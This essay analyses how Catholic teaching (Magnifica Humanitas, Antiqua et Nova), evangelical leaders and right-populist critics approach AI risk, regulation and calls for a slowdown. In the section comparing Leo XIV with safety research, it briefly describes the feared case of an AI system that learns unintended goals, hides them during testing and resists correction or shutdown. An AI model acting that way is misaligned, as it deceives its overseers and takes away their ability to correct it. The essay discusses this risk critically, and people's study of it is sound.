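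This claim is about what intelligence is, not which tasks AI will fail at. A system could outperform every living mathematician and still lack a body, friendships and a wish to know the truth. Someone who thinks understanding is simply the ability to do certain things will find the argument circular, because the departments have defined intelligence to include features a machine cannot have. The departments answer that the functional definition has a worse consequence, because treating intelligence as only a matter of output makes it tempting to value people by their output too. The note states that human dignity does not depend on ability, and that people such as the unborn child, the unconscious person and the suffering older person keep it in full. This connects AI to the Church's teaching on abortion and end-of-life care, subjects on which American conservatives are already used to agreeing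 with Rome.

The note's account of intelligence implies that only a human being can be a moral agent, so a machine cannot take the blame for a decision. When an AI system helps to refuse a loan or misses a tumor, the people who designed, sold and used it may each blame someone else, and it may be hard to work out why the system produced its answer. The departments want the humans who make the decisions to keep ultimate responsibility, and somebody to be accountable at each stage. They also worry about a few companies holding power over the main AI applications.

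The departments repeat Francis's request for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and they discuss extinction in the same passage. They report that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in the technology because the gap is small between machines that can kill precisely on their own and machines capable of destruction on a huge scale. Such systems might act in ways that threaten whole regions or humanity itself. The departments say this danger demands serious attention, but they describe deliberate misuse by malicious people as the more immediate concern. Near the beginning of the note, they mention that some researchers expect or hope for superintelligence and others fear it, but they do not say how likely they think it is.

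### Why Leo XIV chose the name

Francis died in April 2025, and on May 8 the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, who was born in Chicago and is the first pope from the United States. Two days later he told the cardinals that he had chosen the name Leo XIV for several reasons, but mainly because Leo XIII had addressed the social effects of the first great industrial revolution in his encyclical *Rerum Novarum*. The new pope saw "another industrial revolution" under way and said that developments in AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labor.

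Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum* in May 1891, when factory workers in Europe and America had few legal protections and socialism was winning many of them over. He defended private property and rejected socialism, but also wrote that workers had a right to form associations, that employers owed them a living wage, and that the state should step in when workers could not protect themselves. The letter, which neither American party would fully accept today, became the founding text of modern Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on economic and political life.

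By choosing his name, Leo XIV suggested that AI would need a response as weighty as *Rerum Novarum*, and people began to expect an encyclical long before he wrote one. *Rerum Novarum* is about work, wages and the power of owners over people who own little, so a pope who takes it as a model will naturally begin with what AI does to workers and who profits. As early as June 2025, Leo also raised AI's possible effects on children's intellectual and neurological development, in a message to a conference in Rome on AI and corporate governance. By the fall of 2026, The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) described AI as a central moral focus of his papacy.

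### What *Magnifica Humanitas* argues

Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), on May 15, 2026. That day was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican released the letter on May 25, and Leo presented it himself, which most popes have left to cardinals. The Diocese of Hamilton's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical Letter, Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) reports that he called AI an "epochal turning point" and warned against uses of technology that foster exclusion and domination. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department for social questions, quotes him on its page *Magnifica Humanitas* as asking listeners to make "a commitment to stay awake".

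The passages most relevant to AI risk are paragraphs 98 to 117. In paragraph 98, Leo writes that developers cultivate AI more than they build it. The comparison is technically sound. A programmer who writes ordinary software specifies each rule it will follow. The developers of a large language model instead write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output improves. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how the model will behave in a new situation.

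In paragraph 99 Leo denies that AI understands anything, in line with *Antiqua et Nova*. A machine without understanding can still be dangerous, just as a chess program can beat grandmasters without knowing what a king is. Most researchers who worry about loss of control base the worry on what a system can do and what its training has led it to pursue, not on whether it has an inner life. A Catholic can therefore accept paragraph 99 and still take their warnings seriously. But a preacher who quoted that paragraph alone might leave a congregation less worried than before, because listeners could wrongly conclude that a machine that understands nothing cannot be very dangerous.

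In paragraph 104, Leo rejects the common view that technology is morally neutral and that only its use can be good or bad. The encyclical's notes refer to *Antiqua et Nova*, which says that technological products reflect the worldview of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them. For example, a company that designs a chatbot to keep teenagers talking for as long as possible has made a moral choice before any teenager opens the app. If Leo is right, governments have reason to look at how companies design AI, and not only to punish people who misuse it.

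Leo makes his main political request in paragraph 106, where he calls for law, oversight and, at times, a slower pace of development. The words "at times" leave much open, including who would decide when to slow down and what would have to slow. He stops short of calling for a halt to all work on advanced AI, but he asks for more than the Rome Call asked of Microsoft and IBM, because slowing down would cost a company money.

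In paragraph 107, Leo turns to alignment, the technical term for making an AI system act on the goals or values that people intend. He argues that alignment is not sufficient if a few people choose the values. If a company made a very powerful system obey its executives perfectly, many engineers would say it had solved the alignment problem. By Leo's argument, the most important question would still be open, because everyone else would be living under values they had no part in choosing.

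Paragraph 108 is about the ownership of data, which raises a similar question about power. AI companies train their models on text, images and records that millions of people produced, and those people usually have no say in the result and no share in the profit. An owner of data in 2026 is somewhat like a factory owner in 1891, because both control a resource that other people's work created.

In paragraph 110, Leo writes of "disarming" AI. He has used the word broadly since the start of his papacy. In May 2025, he asked journalists to disarm their words, meaning to give up aggressive and hateful language. He discusses AI weapons separately, in chapter five, so "disarming" here seems to cover more than weapons and to include the use of AI for domination.

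Paragraphs 115 to 117 deal with transhumanism, which the Church would reject even if the technology worked safely. Catholics believe a person is a unity of body and soul and that God will raise the body from the dead. Someone who hopes to escape aging by moving a mind into a computer treats the body as equipment and human limits as faults for engineers to fix.

Chapter five covers AI weapons, and its notes cite two further paragraphs of *Antiqua et Nova*. In paragraph 99, *Antiqua et Nova* argues that operating weapons from a distance makes people feel less responsible for the destruction they cause. It adds that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which conflicts with the Catholic principle that war must be a last resort, and that they could set off an arms race that escapes human oversight. Paragraph 103 calls for the strictest ethical scrutiny of AI in weapons.

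For Catholics, some parts of the encyclical carry more authority than others. It teaches as doctrine that human beings have a dignity no machine shares. Its claim that governments should sometimes slow AI development is closer to a prudential judgment, like some of the more specific statements in *Laudato Si'*. A reluctant Catholic can most easily decline to follow the paragraphs with the most direct consequences for AI policy, especially 106.

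### How far this matches AI safety research

Leo and AI safety researchers agree on quite a lot. Both start from the fact that developers do not fully design or understand their systems. They think competition pushes companies and armies to move faster than is wise, they want outside oversight, and they think slowing down may sometimes be right. Both also fear that a small group could use AI to gain power over everyone else, a risk many safety researchers consider catastrophic.

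Leo and AI safety researchers differ on where the main danger comes from. For Leo, it comes mostly from people: owners who exploit workers and users, governments that delegate killing, and a few companies that decide what values a machine will promote. Safety researchers worry about those people too, but their best-known fear is that humans will lose control of a system that learns goals its developers never intended, hides this during testing, and resists being corrected or switched off. In paragraph 107, Leo asks what happens if alignment works but the wrong people benefit, a problem that could arise without superintelligence. The researchers worry that alignment will fail, which could happen even if the whole world had voted on the system's values.

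The passage on existential risk in *Antiqua et Nova* is closer to the researchers' fear, but it ties the risk to weapons and treats misuse as more urgent. Leo came closer in August 2026, when he asked whether humanity risked becoming a "victim of its own inventions". Hale (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments*, a newsletter about the pope and American politics, reports that he was speaking to the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, a public administration body. But the serious problem he named there was people entrusting decisions about human life to machines. His complaint was mainly that officials were giving up control, and the possibility of machines taking it was secondary.

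Campaigners would be misleading people if they presented the pope as sharing their whole argument. A Catholic who accepts everything in the encyclical has strong reasons to support oversight of AI companies and limits on autonomous weapons, and some reason to support a slowdown, but need not believe that an AI system might escape human control and kill everyone. This difference matters less for a bill that addresses both the encyclical's concerns and the risk of losing control, such as one requiring outside inspection of the most capable models. It matters more for rules that make sense only if loss of control is a real possibility, such as a ban on building systems above a certain level of ability.

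Leo's position is also hard to place on the usual scale from enthusiasm to doom. *In the AI revolution, Leo XIV wants a third way* (2026), from the Catholic news site Crux, puts him between *Terminator*, where machines try to wipe people out, and *Wall-E*, where they keep people comfortable and idle. Safety researchers give much less attention to the *Wall-E* danger, but it is serious for a pope who thinks that work is part of human dignity.

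### Migration, climate and a guest from Anthropic

*Magnifica Humanitas* covers AI along with causes that divide Americans by party, including migration and climate change. People who want the letter to persuade conservatives could object to this breadth. A Republican who might have listened to a warning about chatbots or killer robots finds it alongside views on migration that he rejects. He may conclude that the pope is on the left and discount the whole letter. This is plausible because Francis lost credibility among conservatives after *Laudato Si'*. A short letter on AI alone would have given opponents less to attack.

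The Church replies that subjects such as AI and migration belong together. Catholic social teaching applies the same few principles, such as human dignity, the common good and solidarity, to whatever threatens them. On this view, a government that treats a migrant as a number in a database makes the same mistake as an employer who replaces a worker without a thought. Francis had already made the connection in *Laudato Si'*, where he blamed environmental damage on a habit of treating everything as material for technical control, and he returned to the idea when he spoke about AI at the G7. A pope who left out migration to please American conservatives would also be writing for the wrong readers, because most Catholics live outside the United States.

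This is a good answer to the charge that Leo mixed unrelated topics. It is a weaker answer to the worry about persuasion, because a consistent doctrine can still lose readers who dislike one application of it. An opponent can quote only the lines on migration, but a bishop or priest can also preach on paragraph 107 without mentioning migration.

A different problem was that the AI experts at the launch, according to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*, included Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Olah is best known for research into what happens inside neural networks, which bears directly on paragraph 98. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that Olah liked to say developers grow generative AI more than they build it. Leo's wording is very close, but the comparison is common in the field, and the likeness alone does not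 show that he took it from Olah.

Anthropic sells the technology the letter is about, and it gains prestige when one of its founders appears at a papal event. It might also gain from regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with. A skeptic could therefore ask whether the Church was lending its authority to one competitor in an industry it claimed to be judging. Populist audiences distrust technology executives as a class, so seeing a pope and an AI founder at the same event could damage the message for them more than anything in the text.

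In the Church's defense, it has talked to the industry from the beginning. Microsoft and IBM helped launch the Rome Call, and a pope who wants companies to change has to speak to the people who run them. Somebody who studies the inside of neural networks can also tell Vatican officials things that a theologian can't. And paragraph 107 of the encyclical objects to a few people choosing the values, which applies directly to Anthropic because it writes a long document setting out the values it wants Claude to have. None of this removes the conflict of interest. The encyclical's content is stronger evidence that the Church is independent than the guest list is that the industry has captured it, but far more people will see a photograph of the event than will read paragraph 107.

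### The Church in the debate over slowing down

Leo returned to AI repeatedly in the months after the encyclical. On August 25, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reported a speech to Catholic legislators in which Leo said that algorithms were creating a new form of domination. He also warned that AI could threaten the family and become a tool of "economic colonialism". His listeners had votes in parliaments and could act on the speech without waiting for public opinion to change.

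In September the pace of AI development became a public argument. Gina Christian (2026) reports in *Experts*, written for the Catholic news agency OSV News, that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all urged the industry to slow down. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to deliberately pace automated AI development. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that he planned "to encourage it, not rein it in". American Catholics thus had a president and a pope who disagreed about how fast AI should develop, the sort of conflict that produces cross-pressure.

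Pope Leo had been talking about an AI pause long before the uproar, as Molly Wysocki (2026) pointed out in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, an analysis published on September 16 in the Jesuit magazine *America*. Paragraph 106, with its line on a slower pace, was already four months old. The Church could therefore fairly claim that it had not just picked up a fashionable cause, and the timing should make it harder to accuse Leo of following the AI companies' lead or simply answering Trump.

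Two Catholic specialists told OSV News that the calls for a slowdown deserved attention. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes an AI system trained on Church teaching, called the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue". The other, Brian Patrick Green, is a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University and a member of what OSV News calls the Vatican working group on AI ethics. He argued that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgment. That is a sensible reason to listen to them, but they also have money and reputations at stake, and knowing what a technology can do does not make someone a good judge of how society should govern it.

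The Vatican has drawn on such specialists for years. Green was also one of about 20 North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists in a research group under the Vatican's department for culture and education. The group's book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, came out a year before *Antiqua et Nova*. Groups like this let the Vatican learn about the technology from people who share its theology, and they give American journalists Catholic experts to call when AI is in the news, but they have no power over Catholics or companies.

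Leo's own statements that month were frequent and fairly measured. The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns* reported on September 23 that he had urged an international conference in Rome to make sure innovation served human dignity. He renewed his warnings at a Vatican meeting the next day. On his flight back to Rome from France on September 28, journalists asked him directly about the danger. He said he was not "in panic mode" but that "we can't just sit back", according to Colleen Dulle's *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe* (2026) in *America*. The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) adds that he could still "sleep at night", and that he cautioned against dismissing warnings about risks to humanity.

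The pope gave this mild answer four days after a headline reported that he had warned of an "AI apocalypse". A Catholic who saw only the headline might have thought he was predicting the end of the world, while one who read about the press conference would have found him concerned but fairly calm.

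## What American evangelical leaders say about AI

Evangelicals are Protestants who treat the Bible as their highest authority and stress personal conversion. They belong to many denominations or to none, and no single leader has authority over them all. Even within a denomination, national leaders may have no power over a local church. In the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, each church is fully autonomous and cooperates with the others by choice, as one of its pastors explains in *2026 SBC Annual Meeting Report* (Adam, 2026). So when evangelical leaders sign a statement on AI, it binds only the people who signed, and other pastors are free to preach the opposite.

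Southern Baptist delegates vote on resolutions at their annual meeting. Richard Land, who ran the convention's policy arm from 1988 to 2013, wrote in The Christian Post (2023) that a resolution does not bind any individual's conscience but is a serious indicator of where Southern Baptists agree at the time. A resolution has much less authority than an encyclical, but it is better evidence of what its audience thinks, because it passes only if the delegates vote for it, while Leo XIV could publish his encyclical without the support of most Catholics.

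### From the 2019 statement to the 2026 resolutions

The Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), released its Evangelical Statement of Principles on Artificial Intelligence on April 11, 2019, ten months before the Vatican launched the Rome Call. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) reports that about 65 leaders endorsed the statement at first, including convention president J. D. Greear, pastor Matt Chandler and theologian Wayne Grudem. The ERLC has since reported more than 70 endorsers.

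In each of the statement's 12 articles, the signers affirm some claims and deny others. In Article 3, they accept AI as an aid to moral decisions but deny that people can hand over moral responsibility to it. They write that God will judge only humans, for their own actions and for those of their tools. The Vatican departments reached much the same conclusion in *Antiqua et Nova* almost six years later. The signers also deny that the use of AI is morally neutral, and condemn its use for sexual pleasure and coercive data collection.

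Some sympathetic experts found the statement thin. David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that it was stronger on theology than on the practical problems of new technology. Tripp Parker, who worked on machine learning at Amazon and had reviewed the text before publication, called it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the development of AI. Parker's criticism matters more for AI risk, because evangelicals' belief that everyone is inclined to sin can easily lead them to distrust a few executives with a very powerful technology.

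They closed by saying that they "do not fear what is to come," because God knows the future and nothing people create can thwart his plan or replace human beings as bearers of his image.

In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, Southern Baptist delegates meeting in New Orleans overwhelmingly approved a resolution titled *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. The Baptist Paper reported that the Southern Baptist Convention was the first national denomination to pass a definitive statement on the ethics of AI. In the resolution, the delegates complain that developers often pursue profit at grave cost to human dignity. They expect AI to surpass human ability in particular ways, but they hold that human worth comes from being made in God's image, not from what a person does or contributes, so a machine that outperformed everyone would not diminish it.

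The delegates also called on civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care. Anyone seeking Southern Baptist support for a law can point to the word "regulate", but the delegates named no agency, limit or penalty, so a senator could vote for or against almost any AI bill and claim to agree with them.

Three years later, with AI far more prominent in the news, the convention's delegates did not return to it directly. They met in Orlando on June 9 and 10, 2026, two weeks after Leo released his encyclical, and adopted 11 resolutions. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists resolutions on topics including immigration, antisemitism, assisted suicide and political violence, but none that names AI. The closest is a resolution on the physical gathering of the church "in a digital age". Its drafters were worried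 about church attendance, not superintelligence. In the version in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026), they accept digital tools as aids to ministry but insist that baptism and the Lord's Supper cannot happen virtually.

Some of the Southern Baptists the ERLC speaks for evidently do not regard it as fully one of their own. The Associated Press' *Southern Baptist public policy arm survives challenge to its conservative credentials* (2025) reports that the ERLC survived a challenge at the 2025 annual meeting over whether it was conservative enough.

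### The letter to the "AI President"

Two ministers with standing among Trump's supporters wrote to the president about AI on May 21, 2025. The Rev. Samuel Rodriguez leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and spoke at Trump's first inauguration. The Rev. Johnnie Moore, a public relations executive, served on Trump's evangelical board during the 2016 campaign. Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and Tim Clinton, president of the American Association of Christian Counselors, also signed the letter. The online version has about 30 names, but the site invites any Christian leader to sign, and the list includes a retired Church of England vicar and a man who describes himself as "Christian and father".

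The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) opens with praise for Trump, whom the signers call "the AI President" and say leads the world "by Divine Providence". They then introduce the danger by quoting or citing Elon Musk ("our friend"), Bill Gates, Sam Altman and Pope Leo. Next they reassure the president that they are pro-science, favor economic growth and do not want AI to slow down. The central sentence comes after this, and in it they back the rapid development of AI for medicine and other practical uses but reject "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

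Near the end, the signers tell Trump that God has positioned him for "such a time as this", a phrase many evangelicals would recognize from the Book of Esther. In that story, Esther's cousin urges her to risk her life by pleading for her people, and tells her that she may have become queen for exactly this moment. The compliment therefore implies that Trump has a duty to guide AI, and that he could fail at it.

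The letter thus combines a safety demand with loyalty to Trump, so readers can agree with it without thinking he is wrong about anything. If it affected evangelical Republicans, it probably gave them permission to speak, as news of Trump's local win did in Pittsburgh, by showing that a loyal supporter could voice worry about uncontrollable machines.

The letter is vague about how its position would work. The signers insist that America must win the AI race and that "there is no alternative". But Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, points out that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, meaning AI that can do any task better than a human expert. AGI is close to what the signers oppose. They want America to build useful tools quickly and not build uncontrollable machines, but they do not say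 how the government would hold companies to that, or what America should do if China built them anyway. They object to machines "that nobody knows how to control", so a company that claimed to know how to control its system could say that the objection no longer applied, and the signers do not name anyone to check the claim.

In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*, Johnnie Moore described himself as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He listed "uncontrollable machines", weapons and the loss of office jobs among the risks, but he also wanted America to innovate as fast as possible. He blamed "bad, paranoid policy" for a 30-year halt to nuclear power and did not want the same to happen to AI.

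The signers made one concrete request, which was for Trump to create an advisory council or give the job to an existing body. They wanted it to include people of faith, ethicists and others whose main motive was not commercial, and to ask what AI should do as well as what it can do. Moore added that it should be nonpartisan and independent of lobbyists. Trump would have given up almost nothing by agreeing, because the council could only have given advice.

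There is little sign that he did. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025), an overview published in *TIME* seven months later, mentions the letter but no council, and describes Christian leaders who want guardrails as opposing Trump and his allies in the technology industry. This is weak evidence, since a journalist could overlook a minor committee, but a body with real influence over AI policy would have been hard to leave out.

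The letter's tone also affected how it reached conservatives. The Fox News story by Parks (2025), *Trump praised by faith leaders for AI leadership*, put the praise first in its headline and the "potential peril" second. Fox viewers who would never have visited a safety group's website learned from the story that evangelical leaders saw a danger, but people who only glanced at the headline learned mainly that faith leaders had praised Trump.

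### Safety groups in the churches

The letter is on a website belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. FLI representatives also shared it with journalists, according to Perrigo. FLI's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* says Moore launched the letter at an event in Washington, where he sat on a panel with FLI's president, Max Tegmark. This doesn't establish who wrote the letter, but FLI clearly did more than host it.

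The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has courted religious groups since at least 2024, when it ran a workshop at the Museum of the Bible in Washington and Tegmark spoke at a Vatican forum. It later offered up to $1.5 million in grants, usually between $30,000 and $300,000 each, for religious projects on AI. At least four of the 16 projects listed on the page for its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* are evangelical. The Gospel Coalition, a popular evangelical website, is covering AI in a podcast, at a women's conference and in training for ministry leaders. Staff at Wheaton College are writing a curriculum to teach pastors about the spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI. Another project will use small groups to teach American evangelical churches about AI's abilities and risks.

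FLI forbids grantees to spend the money on lobbying or political candidates. Applicants must propose "red lines", uses of AI they consider totally unacceptable, and FLI says each group may choose its own. Its example is the sentence about uncontrollable machines from the letter to Trump. Applicants are therefore free to disagree with FLI, which selects the grantees, but they know what it would like to read.

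Other organizations work directly with clergy and congregations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* describes an FLI-funded pilot with evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques on the West Coast. The institute's partner, AI and Faith, says the two organizations will produce discussion guides and short videos, and will point congregations to opportunities for public comment. The Alliance for Secure AI has an arm for clergy, Faith Leaders for Secure AI, whose draft web page offers pastors a handbook with sermon starters and a benediction. The page names Michael Grayston, a Texas pastor, as a "founding voice". *TIME* had quoted him in December 2025 on his worry that teenagers would confide in AI companions and grow more isolated.

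AI companies also seek out faith leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic has been the most assertive in doing so, at least publicly, and that religious and ethics leaders helped with the document that sets out Claude's values. Brian Boyd, FLI's liaison to American faith groups, told the paper that the companies' interest was partly public relations and partly an earnest attempt to meet a moral obligation, though a critic could say the same of FLI.

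Critics could object that safety groups have recruited the evangelical leaders who warn about AI, so the warning only seems to come from inside the church. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the partisan conservative newsletter The Dossier, makes this charge against Humans First, a group with populist branding whose founders include staff of a San Francisco safety organization. The article targets the populist right, but critics could easily make the same charge against pastors. Conservative writers have already used it against evangelicals on other issues. The American Conservative, for example, called Jim Ball, who led an evangelical environmental network, a "political con artist" who repackaged environmentalism for churches.

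Evangelical leaders published their statement on AI in 2019, about five years before FLI's religious outreach began, and their arguments about dignity, work and moral responsibility come from doctrines much older than computers. Even The Dossier concedes that the safety campaigners "harvested" the views of populists such as Bannon rather than building them. The letter to Trump also includes lines that FLI is unlikely to have chosen, since the signers want America to win the race to AGI, while FLI blames a corporate race for the danger. A skeptic could answer that a shrewd campaigner would accept those lines to get the line about control.

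Outside influence seems most likely in the warning about losing control of AI. The Southern Baptist delegates of 2023 did not mention this risk, but two years later the signers made it their central objection, in terms close to FLI's. By 2025, though, anyone who followed the news could have picked up the idea from Musk or Altman, both of whom the signers cite. Evangelicals seem to have brought their own worries about dignity, while safety groups seem to have helped some of them add loss of control and then helped the combined message reach reporters.

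Whether this harms the messengers depends on what their audience hears about it. Earlier work cited by Adelman and Verkuyten found that insiders lose their advantage when they seem only weakly connected to the group. A pastor who says openly that a safety group paid for the study guide has less to fear than one whose congregation learns it from a hostile newsletter.

### Russell Moore and the Sunday sermon

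Russell Moore (not Johnnie Moore) led the ERLC when it published the 2019 statement. He said then that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI. In a column for Christianity Today, Moore (2025) warned that Christians were "sleepwalking" into a future of AI companions that the Bible describes as hell. But the column was about loneliness and false intimacy, which any pastor might preach on.

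By mid-September 2026, Moore was writing about loss of control. According to its summary, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026) reports that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control, and asks why no one cares. Many evangelicals dislike Silicon Valley executives and have reason to doubt their motives. In the title, Moore, a well-known evangelical, tells them that these executives may still be right.

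Many of Trump's evangelical supporters may not see Russell Moore as an in-group messenger, because he shares their faith but not their politics. He has criticized Trump for a decade. First Things' *When Progressive Foundations Fund Evangelism* accuses him of covertly bringing progressive politics into churches through The After Party, a Bible study program funded mostly by secular foundations on the left. Johnnie Moore has the political standing that Russell Moore lacks, and he used it to ask for an advisory council.

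Neither man has the weekly access to believers that a local pastor has. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* column, describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson began with the Book of Revelation, told his listeners that "AI wants to be God" and explained how AI would fit into the end times. Hutchinson, who is 74 and has preached for about 50 years, said he now hears more anxiety about AI than he has heard about wars or the economy. He gave the sermon in response to questions from a congregation of about 150 that was already worried about AI.

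The same month, a newspaper for Churches of Christ published *Is AI going to kill us?* (Ross, 2026), an interview with a church technology strategist. A headline like that would have seemed odd in a church newspaper a few years earlier.

Other Christian writers are more hopeful about AI or more interested in using it. The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026) expresses confidence that Christ will have the last word and asks how Christians can capture the technology for the Gospel. Steele Billings, who runs the AI business of Gloo, a Christian technology company, argues in Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* that believers must get involved. Mother Jones (2026) quotes a Christian writer, Manidis, who wants the technology industry to explain why innovation is "a moral imperative". In contrast, The Patriot Post's *Who Will Write the Theology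 of the AI Age?* (December 2, 2026) argues that God has already given Christians his word and they need no theology from Silicon Valley.

Evangelicals with orthodox beliefs differ on how seriously to take the risk of human extinction from AI. In Britain, most of the Christian scientists and thinkers in Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* doubted the warnings of September 2026 or urged caution about the hype. John Wyatt thought human extinction "seems overblown", although he expected that powerful AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. Gavin Merrifield was a little cynical about companies that became cautious just as their share prices looked shaky.

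### What pastors tell pollsters

Surveys of American pastors mostly cover how they use AI at work. In figures that Christianity Today (2026) published, 10% of pastors used AI regularly, 32% were experimenting with it, 18% were waiting to see better examples, 18% were deliberately avoiding it and 20% were ignoring it. The Christian polling firm Barna found much wider use. According to Movieguide's *Most Pastors Are Already Using AI*, only 13% of Protestant pastors told Barna that they did not use AI at all, and half used it to brainstorm. Barna surveyed 442 pastors online in December 2025, according to its *New Research*.

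The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a pastor who ignores AI as a subject may still use it in a grammar checker. The first survey's researcher noted that some pastors use AI without knowing it.

Church leaders told Barna they worried about AI's effect on the pastor's own role. Christian Today's *Most pastors are using AI despite some concerns* reports that in Barna's study with the company Pushpay, 65% of church leaders feared AI could displace their spiritual guidance and 70% feared it could reduce their congregation's trust in them. These fears have some basis, since about a third of practicing Christians told Barna that spiritual advice from AI was as good as a pastor's. Yet only 5% of churches had guidelines on AI, according to Barna's *How Church Leaders Are Using AI (And What Concerns Them Most)*.

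These questions don't cover the dangers that FLI and Russell Moore talk about, so a pastor who answers that AI threatens trust in the clergy may think superintelligence is the greatest danger of the age or may never have considered it. The samples also cover Protestant pastors in general, not evangelicals in particular. They do show that most pastors already use AI. A preacher who called for Christians to shun AI altogether would be asking most fellow pastors to give it up, while one who distinguished useful tools from uncontrollable machines would not.

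### Whether the end times call for action

Belief that the world is approaching its biblical end could push a listener toward action or resignation. Someone who thinks the Book of Revelation foretells AI may conclude that nobody can stop it, and that people should repent and convert others while there is time. Someone else may conclude that Christians must refuse to cooperate with it. The surveys of pastors do not connect beliefs about prophecy with views on AI policy, so the evidence comes from what leaders have said and done.

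Hutchinson's remarks lean toward resignation. He told Higgins that the more people hear forecasts of doom, the more they think the preacher and the Bible must have been right. On this view, an AI researcher's warning confirms a prophecy, which gives people no obvious reason to call a senator. But one pastor's comment is weak evidence of what 150 people did afterward, let alone millions, and Higgins treats churches as a political risk for the AI companies because churches are good at organizing people.

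Evangelical institutions have called for AI regulation while also expecting God to end the world. In 2023, Southern Baptist delegates affirmed that God would do so in his own time and that no technology could usurp his power. In the same resolution, they called for regulation and said they approached AI with "eschatological hope", meaning hope based on how God will bring history to a close. The signers of a 2019 evangelical statement said they did not fear AI and urged the church to get involved early. Committees worded both documents carefully, and a sermon on the Antichrist may leave a different impression.

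Doctrine may have more influence on which dangers evangelicals find believable. If God will end history himself, no machine can wipe out humanity first, so a warning about extinction may sound like a denial of his power. However, Revelation describes a beast whose image speaks and who lets nobody buy or sell without his mark, so a listener who knows the passage needs little persuading that a few people could use AI to control everyone else. Safety campaigners who lead with extinction may therefore be choosing the claim that evangelicals find hardest to accept.

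People who want AI to develop faster can also invoke the Antichrist prophecy. The investor Peter Thiel has suggested in lectures that the Antichrist might use hostility to AI to gain political power, which would make regulation the threat. Andrea Sparks, a Texas campaigner against online child exploitation, told Chow that hearing this "blew my mind". She thinks AI companions draw people away from the commandments to love God and one another. Evangelicals who expect the Antichrist could side with either Thiel or Sparks, depending on whose account of the threat they trust.

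## Right-populist critics of the AI companies

Thiel is also a major Republican donor, and some conservatives do not want investors like him steering their movement. "He doesn't share my values," Rachel Bovard told Jon Stokes, a conservative who builds AI software and wrote *Silicon Rebellion*, a long Blaze Media article on the right's quarrel over AI. Bovard helps organize the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), a meeting of the nationalist right where several critics of the AI companies spoke in September 2025.

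These critics have different kinds of influence. Bannon talks to Trump's base through *War Room*. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, can introduce legislation. Geoffrey Miller is a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico. Joe Allen covered AI for *War Room* and wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book about transhumanism. He later joined the activist group Humans First. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a Tea Party veteran who co-founded Women for Trump.

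### What they object to

Hawley made the fullest case about jobs in a speech at NatCon on September 4, 2025. He cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and said self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work almost instantly. Hawley wanted to reserve most jobs for people. He said that only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatments, and that companies should have to report each time they replace a worker with a machine. A ban on driverless trucks would cover safe ones as well as dangerous ones, so this part of the speech has little to do with whether AI is safe. Bannon has also warned his audience about job losses for more than a year.

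Hawley called the protection of children "our lodestar" for AI rules. He told the conference that Meta's internal documents had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and he blamed ChatGPT for encouraging a teenager's suicide. He asked for enforceable technical standards and serious thought about age checks. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Clare Morell of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, both conservative think tanks, focus on child protection. This may be the easiest of the complaints to win support for. Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, quotes a White House correspondent telling Bannon that the whole country would sympathize with the case for protecting children.

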